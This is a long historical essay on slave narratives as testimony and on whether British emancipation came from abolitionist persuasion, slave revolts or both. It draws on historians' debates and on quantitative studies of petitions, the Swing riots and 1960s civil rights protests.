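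Slave states in the American South generally barred black people, free or enslaved, from testifying against white people, so an enslaved woman could not have testified against her owner. Douglass describes how an overseer named Austin Gore shot a slave called Demby, and nobody could bring a case because the only witnesses were slaves. Later, four white apprentices beat Douglass in a Baltimore shipyard while about fifty white men watched. His master took him to a magistrate, who could do nothing unless a white man testified, and none did. The same rule applied in Washington, where Northup brought charges in 1853 against the dealer who had sold him. The court refused to hear his testimony, and the dealer went free.

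The narratives therefore served partly as a trial, with readers as the jury. Readers could not free anyone or punish Gore, but Douglass was at least able to name him.

### Evidence from the slaveholders

Abolitionists had a particular reason to worry about proof in the 1840s. In 1838 they had published the *Narrative of James Williams*, which a white poet took down from a man who said he had escaped from Alabama. Southerners replied that the people and plantations in it did not exist. The publishers made inquiries, declared the story wholly false and withdrew the book. In 2013 the historian Hank Trent concluded that Williams had been a slave, under another name, and had disguised much of his story. Fugitives had good reasons to change names, but readers could not tell whether a story with changed names was true.

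For *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist organiser Theodore Weld, his wife Angelina Grimké and her sister Sarah went through thousands of Southern newspapers and copied out what slaveholders themselves had printed. The most damaging items were notices for runaways, in which owners listed scars, brands, iron collars and missing ears so that a stranger could recognise the person. Micajah Ricks of North Carolina advertised for a woman and wrote that he had burned her face with a hot iron a few days before she left, trying to make the letter M.

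Readers who suspected fugitives of exaggerating had little reason to suspect Ricks, who paid for the notice himself and had no wish to discredit slavery. Weld also included statements from witnesses, nearly all of them white, whom he asked for facts rather than opinions. Historians usually estimate that the book sold about 100,000 copies in its first year, several times as many as Douglass's *Narrative* sold in eight years. Douglass himself frequently quoted Weld's book.

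Owners placed the notices because people ran away, and Ricks published what he had done to the woman while trying to get her back. But Weld could use only what owners chose to print. They described a slave's scars so that someone could catch her, and had no reason to describe what she thought about her children or why she had left.

Pringle used a similar argument in Prince's defence. He wrote that even if everything she said was false, Wood's own letter showed that he had refused a good price for her freedom and so kept her from her husband. Douglass got more useful evidence from an opponent. A. C. C. Thompson of Delaware, who had known him as a slave, wrote to a newspaper that the *Narrative* was a pack of lies and that the men it portrayed as villains were respectable. Douglass thanked him for confirming that he had been a slave and that those men existed, and reprinted the attack in his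 next Irish edition.

### Where Equiano was born

Equiano's book has its own credibility problem. In 1999 Vincent Carretta, who had edited it, argued that Equiano was probably born in South Carolina and had reconstructed his African childhood from what others told him. The Nation's *The True Story of Equiano* describes the dispute. Carretta's main evidence is Equiano's 1759 London baptismal record and a 1773 naval muster roll, both of which give Carolina as his birthplace. The historian Paul Lovejoy replied that Equiano knew Igbo words and customs that a boy from Carolina was unlikely to know, and that his godparents may have supplied the birthplace in the church register.

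Opponents had questioned Equiano's birthplace in 1792, when two London newspapers claimed that he came from a Danish island in the Caribbean. He answered in later editions by naming people who remembered him arriving in England speaking only an African language. Neither side has conclusive evidence, and the written records are hard to dismiss because he was an adult when he joined the crew listed in 1773.

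If Carretta is right, the chapters on Africa and the slave ship are not testimony, because Equiano did not live through what they describe. They would still be a fairly accurate report of what other people went through, since ships' surgeons and sailors described the same conditions. His account of the navy, the Caribbean and the purchase of his freedom would be unaffected, and other records support much of it. But he would have been dishonest about his own life, which matters more for a witness than for most writers. His choice would also show that the abolition campaign in 1789 wanted a victim of the slave trade who could describe the crossing.

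### Douglass refuses to argue

On 5 July 1852 Douglass told a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York, what Independence Day meant to a slave. He said he would not try to prove that slaves were human or that slavery was wrong. Slaveholders had already conceded that slaves were human, he said, by making laws for them to obey. Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two if a white man did, and Southern states fined people for teaching slaves to read. He pointed out that nobody made such laws about cattle. He saw no need to prove that slavery was wrong because everyone knew that their own enslavement would be wrong.

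In *Deliberation and Emancipation*, Yaure (2018) interprets Douglass's refusal to debate whether black people belonged to the moral community as a strategy. Agreeing to the debate would have treated the question as open, and slaveholders could then have settled it in their own favour by keeping people ignorant and pointing to their ignorance. Douglass would also have put his own right to speak in doubt, since an audience unsure whether black people were its equals could hardly accept a black man's word on the matter. Martin Delany, another black abolitionist, saw the same problem but was less hopeful, because he thought white listeners would hear even a flat declaration of equality as one more claim for them to assess.

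The speech poses a problem for the view that testimony teaches the powerful what they do not know. Douglass told his audience that "it is not light that is needed, but fire", because he thought they lacked the will to act on what they already knew. But he did not give up on testimony, and published a longer autobiography three years later. The two positions are compatible if people can know in general that slavery is wrong without knowing, or caring, what happened to Demby. The speech also contains much of the argument he said he would not make.

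### What modern experiments have found

Political scientists have tested experimentally whether personal stories change attitudes today, which can't be done for the readers of 1845. For *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent 56 canvassers to the homes of 501 voters in Miami. They randomly assigned voters to either a ten-minute conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to connect this with what transgender people go through. These voters were less prejudiced afterwards, and still were three months later. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective.

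The larger follow-up by Kalla and Broockman (2020), *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, comes closer to separating the effect of stories from that of arguments. In three experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, some voters heard only arguments for including unauthorised immigrants. Others heard the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the canvasser, who took care not to judge. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations with stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

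An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. That is a small change, but few methods in this field have produced one that lasts for months. It could matter in a close vote, but it would not turn a defender of slavery into an opponent.

These conversations also differ from reading a book, because voters told their own stories as well as hearing one. The canvassers didn't accuse voters of anything, whereas Douglass accused his readers' churches of hypocrisy. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), a later paper by Kalla and Broockman, is more encouraging for authors. It compared several parts of the method and found the most consistent support for simply hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Still, these voters would have lost little by changing their minds, so the results are much more relevant to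 bystanders in Boston or Birmingham than to planters.

The "identifiable victim effect", the idea that people give more to help one named person than many anonymous ones, is too uncertain to explain why slave narratives sold. In a well-known study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people gave roughly twice as much after reading about a hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. This would seem to suggest that a single life like Prince's would move readers more than Weld's thousand witnesses. But a meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.05 across 41 effects. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) reanalysed those studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated parts of the 2007 study with 1,004 people and found no effect. Their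 participants made hypothetical donations, while those in the original gave real money, so the effect may survive in some settings.

### Could anyone isolate their effect?

The narratives most clearly affected their writers' own lives. Equiano made money and Douglass gained his legal freedom, but Prince did not gain her freedom in Antigua and, as far as anyone knows, never got her husband back. The narratives' effect on slavery is much harder to measure because so much else was happening. Equiano published in the middle of a national campaign. A large slave revolt in Jamaica and a reform of Parliament came between Prince's *History* and the Act of 1833. Slavery in the United States continued for twenty years after Douglass's first edition and ended in a war.

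A historian could compare towns where Equiano sold his book with similar towns he never visited, counting the petitions and signatures each sent to Parliament before and after his visits. His subscription lists survive, as do the texts or totals of many petitions. But he went where local abolitionists would receive him, and those towns were more likely to petition anyway. The comparison would need cases where something unrelated to local opinion, such as an illness or a flooded road, determined which towns he reached.

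The economist Desmond Ang (2023) studied the effects of another story about race, *The Birth of a Nation*, the 1915 film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan. The film toured the country but could play only where there was a suitable theatre, so Ang could compare counties that got it with counties that did not. Lynchings rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived. A popular story can therefore change conduct on a large scale, and researchers can sometimes show it, but this story was false and made people more violent. No comparable study of the slave narratives seems to exist.

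Without one, historians mostly have to rely on readers who described their own reactions. In February 1791, a few days before he died, the Methodist leader John Wesley wrote to Wilberforce about a tract by "a poor African", almost certainly Equiano. He was struck most by the fact that a black man's oath against a white man counted for nothing in the colonies. He called this villainy and urged Wilberforce to carry on. The book had evidently taught him something, or at least made him feel its force, but he had published his own attack on slavery in 1774, fifteen years before it came out.

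## The view that outsiders ended slavery, tested on British emancipation

Wesley had never been a slave and did not depend on slavery for his living. Historians who credit outsiders with abolition argue that enough people like him in Britain came to oppose slavery and organised until their government gave way. Some of these historians think Douglass, who credited both outsiders and rebels, gave the rebels too much credit.

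### Marques on revolts and emancipation laws

The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques makes the fullest case against crediting slave revolts with abolition in his essay *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*. *Who Abolished Slavery?* (Drescher and Emmer, 2010) includes the essay and replies from about a dozen other historians. The view Marques opposed had official backing. UNESCO commemorates abolition every year on 23 August, the anniversary of the rising in Saint-Domingue, and its website called captives and slaves the first fighters for abolition. The French historian Nelly Schmidt had written that a slave rebellion preceded and hastened every emancipation decree in the French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies.

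Marques answers that this is true only if a revolt can "precede" a law by decades or even centuries. He says most Western countries passed their emancipation laws without a revolt beforehand. He also doubts that all rebels were fighting slavery as such. Schmidt counts revolts, poisonings, escapes, suicides and even a slave's daily survival as parts of one struggle, but Marques thinks people had different reasons for them. The evidence about conspiracies is especially poor, because courts usually obtained confessions by torture and frightened whites probably invented some of the plots. Finally, slaves also resisted in antiquity and the Middle Ages, and nobody abolished slavery then. Schmidt has to explain either why those earlier revolts led to no abolition, if they were antislavery, or what made the later ones different, if they were not.

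The count of laws is less one-sided than Marques suggests. In July 1848 the governor of the Danish West Indies freed the slaves there while thousands of them stood outside a fort on St Croix demanding freedom, but the Dutch freed theirs in 1863 without a comparable revolt. The Dutch case gives little support to the view that outsiders ended slavery either, because the Netherlands had hardly any abolitionist movement, as the historian Alec Ryrie (2015) notes in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*.

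Under the argument about motives, the rebels must meet a high standard. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is quite correct to see slave uprisings as signs of an antislavery mindset. He added that most slaves hoped to free themselves and the people they cared about, because until the middle of the eighteenth century they could hardly imagine destroying the whole system. A woman who fights to get her children off a plantation opposes slavery in the way that matters most to the plantation's owner, whatever she thinks about slavery elsewhere.

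Marques's best point is about earlier ages, and Tam also raises it against Anderson. Any rival account has to explain what had changed by the 1780s.

### Why a movement began in the 1780s

Drescher answers that ordinary British people began to take political action against slavery in large numbers. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition against the slave trade. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites Drescher's estimate that by 1833 about one in five British men over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition. Most signatories were artisans, shopkeepers and others of middling rank, and few could vote. No other slaveholding power had a movement of this size.

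That leaves the question of why there was a petition for them to sign. Like Tam, Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that disapproval of slavery was already common. He thought it had done very little because people took slavery to be the way the world worked. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains that holding a moral view is very different from acting on it, and that people usually find ways to live with the gap. He compares this to his own meat-eating, which he regards as indefensible but has not given up.

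When American colonists demanded liberty from Parliament in the 1770s, their British critics called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side planned to free anyone, but this exchange of blame made slavery begin to look like something people had chosen, and opposing it became a way to show one's own virtue. Britain's defeat in the American Revolution in 1783 then led some of its elite to ask what was wrong with the empire.

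English Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade that same year. In the *Zong* case, also that year, a slave ship's owners claimed insurance for more than 130 captives whom the crew had drowned. Equiano told Granville Sharp about the case, so some of the campaign's most powerful evidence came from a former slave before the campaign had begun. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee of 1787 were Quakers. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican who made the campaign his life's work, the most important individual in it.

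A weaver in Nottingham gave up almost nothing by signing a petition, as Brown points out, because slavery was overseas and he owned no slaves. In the earlier model, his gain from the practice (G) was close to zero, so even a small concern for the victims (w) was enough to turn him against it. Having so little at stake is the main advantage outsiders have over slaveholders as moral judges, but it is also a weakness, because people who risk nothing may not look closely at what they are asking for. Brown says the abolitionists took no interest in what enslaved people wanted, and nearly all of them expected the freed people to go on working.

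The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah instead attributes the change in public opinion to honour. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he argues that moral arguments against slavery, duelling and Chinese footbinding had long been familiar but changed nothing until each practice became dishonourable. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books identifies three ways in which honour contributed to abolition in Appiah's account. Britain wanted to look better than its former colonies. The new industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petition. Workers beginning to take pride in manual labour felt that slavery degraded it.

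The reviewer thinks that honour explains only part of the change and that Appiah underestimates religion. Quakers, Methodists and evangelical Anglicans had changed their views about sin and suffering during the eighteenth century, so the moral arguments were not simply old ones that people had ignored. National honour also did not reliably favour abolition, because Britons took pride in the security of property too, and slaveholders appealed to that pride until the end.

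### Whether Britain had stopped needing slavery

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable, and that talk of virtue concealed this change of interests. In his account, profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's early industry, but the Caribbean colonies declined after American independence. They survived on duties that kept out cheaper foreign sugar, and manufacturers who wanted free trade came to see them as a burden.

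Most historians now reject the simplest form of this argument. Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave system was growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against slavery and the slave trade cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, including naval patrols, lost commerce and higher sugar prices. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He accepts that slavery had weakened in some colonies, such as Barbados, and thinks historians have more to learn about its links with industry.

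A weaker version of Williams's argument is easier to defend. Sugar could have remained very profitable for planters while providing a shrinking share of Britain's income. Fewer people in Britain would then have had a reason to defend slavery, even if it was worth as much as ever to those who still owned slaves.

### Which places petitioned

Figueroa and Fouka tested a version of this idea in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation. They start from a simple model of when a group will campaign. Let v be the value a group places on abolition and y the income it gets from slavery. Let c be the cost of campaigning and d the amount by which the group's support raises the chance of success. The group joins when

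v > y + c/d

Some invented numbers show how a movement could spread. With c = 2 and d = 0.25, a group with no income from slavery joins only if v is above 8. Quakers with v = 10 join at once, while manufacturers with v = 6 stay out. If the manufacturers get richer and their support counts for more, raising their d to 0.4, their threshold falls to 5 and they join too. Campaigning also gets easier as more people do it. If c then falls to 1, the threshold for a less powerful group (d = 0.25) is 4, so shopkeepers with v = 5 join, though a planter with a large income from slavery (y) never does.

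To see whether industry had this effect, the two researchers assigned 12,124 antislavery petitions from between 1788 and 1833 to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly figures exist for industry in each parish, so they used two substitutes. One combined the share of a parish lying over coal with the growth of coal use across England. The other combined the number of water mills in the fifteenth century with the growth of English industrial output. They tested whether petitions increased faster in parishes that were industrialising by these measures.

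Over the whole period, petitions grew about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21 per cent more in the parishes with the most medieval mills than in those with none. Because the mills might have stood in places that differed in other ways, Figueroa and Fouka also predicted their location from the land's slope and water flow. This method gave an effect in the same direction but about twenty times as large. They suggest reasons for the difference, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

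They also looked at individuals. Trade directories list occupations for 281 of the 2,348 people named on a surviving Manchester petition from 1806. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, and tended to sign early. In the Parliament of 1833, MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to vote at least once with the antislavery side, or 27 points after the researchers adjusted for party, religion and other differences. Slave-owning MPs were about 20 points less likely to do so.

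Interests alone do not explain these votes. Only 7 per cent of MPs with noble titles had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of merchants, yet the nobles were no more supportive of abolition. Industrialists spoke more than others about harm and fairness, even when the debate was not about slavery. Their views on free trade did not explain their votes, which counts against the motive Williams attributed to them.

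The study explains where support came from better than it explains when Parliament acted. It compares parishes within the same year, so it can't measure the effect of anything that affected the whole country at once, such as news of a revolt. Its model includes Quakers, industrialists, the middle classes, landed elites and planters, but not the enslaved.

### Three revolts, 1816 to 1832

Three large revolts took place in Britain's Caribbean colonies between the end of the slave trade and the end of slavery. The table compares them with an earlier revolt in Jamaica. The figures are approximate, and colonial officials had little reason to count everyone the militia shot.

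| Revolt | People involved | White deaths | Deaths among the enslaved | Response in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, 1760 to 1761 | 1,500 or more | About 60 | Over 500, including executions and suicides | More troops for the colony |
| Barbados, April 1816 | People on about 70 estates | 1 | About 120 during the revolt; 144 executions after trial | Wilberforce dropped a reform bill |
| Demerara, August 1823 | 10,000 to 12,000 | 2 or 3 | About 250, including some 30 executions | Outcry over a missionary's death |
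| Jamaica, December 1831 to January 1832 | Up to 60,000 | 14 | About 200 in the fighting; over 300 executions | Parliamentary inquiries, then the Act of 1833 |

Each of the three later revolts followed news of reform in London. In 1815 Wilberforce had proposed a register of slaves to stop planters from smuggling in new ones. Planters in Barbados denounced the plan so loudly that many slaves took it for a plan to free them. Nanny Grigg, an enslaved domestic worker, told others that freedom was due at New Year and that they should fight for it as people had in Saint-Domingue. In 1823 the government recommended milder treatment, including an end to the whipping of women. The governor of Demerara, now part of Guyana, delayed announcing these measures, and slaves there concluded that their masters were hiding a grant of freedom. Similar rumours spread in Jamaica in 1831.

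This sequence supports Marques, who says that historians who link revolts to emancipation have generally got cause and effect backwards. British abolitionists unintentionally helped to cause these revolts. But as well as passing on rumours, the slaves had worked out that their masters were losing support in London and judged that this was the time to act.

The Barbados revolt, in which rebels burned perhaps a quarter of the island's sugar crop, did not help the slaves in Parliament. Wilberforce gave up his bill, and the House of Commons asked the Prince Regent to condemn the rising and deny any plan for emancipation. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain had petitioned against the revival of the French slave trade two years earlier, but this large antislavery public had not yet taken up emancipation.

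### How missionaries carried the news

News of the Demerara revolt also embarrassed the abolitionists at first. That changed when they learned how the colony had treated John Smith, a white missionary from the London Missionary Society. Quamina, one of the men the authorities blamed for the revolt, was a deacon in Smith's chapel. A court martial sentenced Smith to death for not reporting what he knew, and he died of consumption in his cell in February 1824, before the king's reprieve arrived. The Commons debated the case that June and rejected a motion of censure by 193 votes to 146. Ryrie observes that Smith's death caused far more outcry in Britain than the deaths of some 250 slaves.

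In Jamaica, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike for the days after Christmas 1831. He asked people to refuse to work unless their owners paid them. The rebels killed few people, so Ryrie is fair in that respect to call the protest astonishingly peaceful, but they burned houses and sugar works on many estates. The colony put its losses at more than £1.1 million. Sharpe told a missionary who visited him in prison that he would rather die on the gallows than live in slavery. The authorities hanged him on 23 May 1832.

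White colonists blamed the missionaries. Mobs pulled down Baptist and Methodist chapels, and one covered a Methodist missionary with tar and feathers. His supporters exhibited his soiled neckerchief around Britain. William Knibb, a Baptist whom the authorities had arrested and released, sailed to England that spring. His society had always told its missionaries to keep out of politics, and its leaders urged him to be careful. Knibb told the society's annual meeting that he would speak out whatever the consequences, and then toured the country calling for immediate emancipation.

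Knibb was a proxy, someone who speaks for victims who cannot speak for themselves. British readers could already buy Mary Prince's *History*, but no slave from Jamaica could go on a speaking tour. Many churchgoers had given money to build the chapels that the mobs destroyed, and they believed the missionaries but would not have believed them if the missionaries had been black. This was testimonial injustice, and the abolitionists benefited from it. The missionaries' reports also began with what slaves had done. Without the strike, the colonists would have had less reason to attack the chapels, and Knibb might have stayed in Jamaica and kept quiet as his missionary society wished.

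### From the committees of 1832 to the end of apprenticeship

Both Houses set up committees on slavery in 1832. The Lords did so at the urging of peers with West Indian estates, who hoped an inquiry would cause delay. The Commons acted on a motion by Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as the abolitionists' leader there. The witnesses included planters, naval officers and missionaries, Knibb among them, but nobody who was then a slave. Members wanted to know whether free people would work for wages and whether slaves would rebel again if Parliament did nothing. The Commons committee reached no firm conclusion but published the evidence.

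In May, Buxton had already raised the danger of another revolt. He asked how the government would respond to a general rising, and warned that the public would not support a war against people who were fighting for their freedom. This adds public opposition to the argument from danger that Douglass later described. A revolt is harder to suppress if voters object to suppressing it, so the growth of antislavery opinion in Britain gave the slaves more leverage in Jamaica.

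The Reform Act of June 1832 abolished many small constituencies that rich patrons had controlled and gave seats to industrial towns. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the Act's purpose had nothing to do with slavery, but that it produced a Parliament far more open to abolitionist lobbying. At the election that December, campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate emancipation, and more than a hundred who did won seats.

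Parliament received over 5,000 petitions against slavery in 1833, with 1.3 to 1.5 million signatures. One from women had 187,000 names and needed four men to carry it into the Commons. The government introduced its emancipation plan on the same day, 14 May. It first offered the owners a loan of £15 million and proposed to keep the slaves working for them as "apprentices" for twelve years. After bargaining with both sides, it changed the loan to a gift of £20 million and shortened the apprenticeship to six years for field workers and four for others.

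The Act took effect on 1 August 1834. It freed children under six at once and turned most of the other 800,000 or so slaves into apprentices, who owed their former owners up to forty-five hours of unpaid work a week. It did not apply to the territories of the East India Company. The £20 million paid to owners was about 5 per cent of Britain's yearly output, according to Figueroa and Fouka, and the state finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The payment came to roughly £25 for each slave, but the slaves themselves received nothing. Brown attributes the payment to wealthy people's fear that if Parliament could confiscate one kind of property, it might confiscate others.

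Many apprentices refused to accept the arrangement. On the first day, a crowd in Port of Spain, Trinidad, protested outside Government House against the six-year term. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker merchant from Birmingham, went to the West Indies to see how the system worked. In Jamaica he paid for the freedom of James Williams, an apprentice of about eighteen, and brought him to England. (This was not the fugitive of the same name whose American narrative caused a scandal a year later.) In 1837 Williams published an account of floggings and a treadmill in a local workhouse, and an official inquiry in Jamaica largely confirmed it. Facing a new petition campaign and the risk of unrest if they freed some apprentices two years before others, the colonial legislatures ended the system for everyone on 1 August 1838.

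### A revolt with no audience

The earlier Jamaican revolt in the table began on 7 April 1760 under a leader known as Tacky, and fighting continued in other parts of the island until late the following year. Most of the rebels came from the Gold Coast, now Ghana, and some had probably been soldiers there. They timed the revolt to coincide with Britain's war with France. The planter Edward Long, who was not a neutral witness, later claimed that they had meant to kill the whites, enslave any black people who refused to join them, and divide the island into small states. If he was right, this was a revolt of the kind Marques has in mind.

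Regular troops, militia and Maroons put the revolt down. The Maroons were free descendants of earlier runaways and had a treaty with the British. The colony banned obeah, a spiritual practice that it blamed for the rebels' courage, and tightened its rules on meetings and on the movement of free black people. The British government sent more soldiers. Some people in Britain sympathised with slaves who rebelled. Samuel Johnson, the author of the *Dictionary*, once proposed a toast at Oxford to the next insurrection in the West Indies. But there was no antislavery society to organise them, and no missionary to come home and describe what had happened.

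The rebels of 1760 killed four times as many white people as those of 1831, yet they achieved much less in London, which suggests that the audience mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because far more people took part in 1831 and Parliament had changed by 1833. An audience alone also seems not to have been enough. Between the autumn of 1830 and the spring of 1831, before Sharpe's strike, Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions against slavery, about as many as in 1833, but passed no emancipation law.

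A revolt failed to end slavery in 1760, when there was no abolition movement, and petitions failed in 1831, before the strike. Parliament passed the emancipation Act when it faced both resistance and a movement. Resistance and a receptive public therefore probably worked together, but the Reform Act came between the strike and the vote on emancipation, so we can't tell what the old Parliament would have done after the strike or what the new one would have done without it.

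### What each side cannot explain

Robin Blackburn and Hilary Beckles replied to Marques in Drescher and Emmer's volume. Marques had called his essay "An Overinterpretation", and Beckles, a Barbadian historian, called his reply "A Misinterpretation". Beckles has long argued that enslaved people were the Caribbean's first abolitionists and had fought slavery for well over a century before abolitionists formed a committee in London. Blackburn, a British historian, gives more weight to politics. In *The Overthrow of Colonial Slavery* (1988) he argued that slavery fell where slave resistance coincided with antislavery campaigns and a political crisis that weakened the government.

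Blackburn's account fits the years 1831 to 1833 well. It also offers an answer to Marques's point about antiquity, since Spartacus had no allies in the Roman Senate. Marques could reply that this makes the allies the new element, and so they explain the timing of abolition. He would be right about why it came in the nineteenth century and not in antiquity. But he would still have to explain why Parliament did little in response to the petitions of 1831 but much more in response to those of 1833, and why Buxton warned the Commons about another revolt.

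Beckles has the opposite difficulty, because if the slaves' own struggle was the main cause, it is hard to explain why Tacky's revolt brought only more soldiers, or why the Barbados revolt set reform back. The Act of 1833 also freed people in colonies such as Bermuda, where there had been no large revolt. Slaves there had little leverage and gained from what had happened in Jamaica and Britain.

The compensation paid to slaveholders is some evidence that the British public had not fully accepted the slaves' view of slavery by 1833. Cugoano had told British readers in 1787 that a slaveholder robs his slave every day. If Parliament had agreed with him, it would have had reason to compensate the slaves.

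## Whether later movements succeeded by persuasion or by pressure

The Reform Act of 1832, which produced the Parliament that voted for emancipation, followed a rising by people who had little to do with the campaign for the Act. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, which took away their winter work. Over the next few months labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and farmhouses and demanded money or food from farmers and clergymen. They signed many threatening letters with the name of an invented avenger, Captain Swing. They had no union or party, and most wanted work and better wages. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The Swing riots help to separate the effects of pressure from those of persuasion because the rioters were not arguing for the Act they may have helped to pass.

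In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the principle of the Whig government's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became a referendum on the bill. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and farm labourers could not. Reformers (the Whigs and a few Radicals) increased their share of the seats in the average English constituency from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

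The economists Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots contributed to this swing. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the election results. After allowing for earlier Whig support, patronage and the local economy, they found that each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. They estimated that the riots raised the average share from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent, which they call about half of the actual increase, though it is closer to two-fifths.

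To address the possibility that riots broke out mainly in places that were turning to reform anyway, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. Travel time from Sevenoaks could therefore predict how many riots a constituency would see for reasons unrelated to its politics. This gave an effect about five times as large, which is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The riots also did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, before nearly all the riots took place.

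Aidt and Franck attribute the effect to fear, partly because the effect faded with distance. Voters everywhere could read about the riots, but riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference. Voters close by had seen the fires or knew the farmers who had lost their machines. Wealthy people in England had worried since 1789 that radicals would lead the poor in a revolution, and France had another revolution in July 1830. A limited reform might keep the middle classes from joining one in England. Grey told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

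Nobody can observe what those voters felt. Some may have learned from the riots how desperate the labourers were, which would count as persuasion. But pity is an unlikely reason to support a bill that gave the labourers nothing, proposed by a government that was transporting them to penal colonies. Most labourers did not get the vote until 1884. The riots gave them leverage, but they had no say in what the concession would be or who would get it.

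Peaceful campaigning also mattered. Aidt and Franck found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that rural riots had no influence on how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the majority was a single vote. Violence in towns had some influence, and petitions and public meetings had more. This is compatible with their result for the election, because most members did not live in the places they represented and many had probably not seen the fires. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also prompted democratic reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

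### Black protest and white votes

American civil rights campaigners in the early 1960s had to move people who would never see a march in person. Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting. Congress could override those states, and nearly all its members were white. Organisers chose Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 and Selma in 1965 because they expected the police there to attack peaceful marchers in front of reporters. They often planned protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Between December 1962 and mid-1963, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 to 48 per cent.

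In *Agenda Seeding*, the political scientist Wasow (2020) tested whether such protests changed votes. He combined records of black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with county results in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He treated a county as exposed if a protest of some size took place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. He used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests. To find out how white people voted, he repeated the analysis in counties that were at least 90 per cent white.

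| Protests | Basis of the comparison | Change in Democratic vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1964 to 1972 | The same counties over time | Up 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Violent, 1964 to 1972 | The same counties over time | Down 2.2 to 5.4 |
| Violent, April 1968 | Similar counties with and without violence nearby | Down 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 |

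The last row relies on a natural experiment. After a gunman murdered Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, people rioted in more than a hundred cities, but riots were less likely where it rained. If rain that week affected the November vote only by preventing riots, Wasow could compare wet and dry places as if the riots had been assigned by chance. As a check, he found that rain in the days before the murder and in the rest of April, when there was little violence, did not predict the vote. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests of that April. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had lost to Richard Nixon, won about three-quarters of the simulations.

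Wasow thinks the press carried these effects to voters. In a sample of newspaper articles, "march" was about two and a half times as common in reports of nonviolent protests as in reports of violent ones, and "shot" was about three times as common in reports of violent protests. When police attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers covered the protest more and still wrote about rights. When protesters used violence, reporters focused on riots and disorder, even if the police had held back.

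This is mostly evidence of persuasion, but the same campaigns also pressured people nearby. Black shoppers in Birmingham boycotted the downtown stores, and in May 1963 merchants who were losing trade agreed to desegregate their lunch counters. The boycott put no pressure on a television viewer in Ohio, so the campaign had to persuade him. Like the Nottingham weaver who petitioned against slavery, he had little to lose by agreeing.

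The rainfall method has well-known weaknesses. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations of the assumption that weather affects an outcome by only one route. Wasow's checks on other weeks partly address this objection, but they can't rule out that rain just after King's murder also kept people away from peaceful memorial marches, which might have affected white voters differently. Wasow also simulates the election as if King had lived, but he adjusts only for the votes lost because of the riots, and nobody knows what King would have done that summer.

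A critic in Current Affairs (2020) objected to how such research is framed, because the questions people study influence what they believe. Wasow asks which tactics lost protesters white support. Someone else might ask why so many white voters responded to the riots by supporting a candidate who promised law and order. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Daniela Blei quotes, warns against applying the results to the present, since racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

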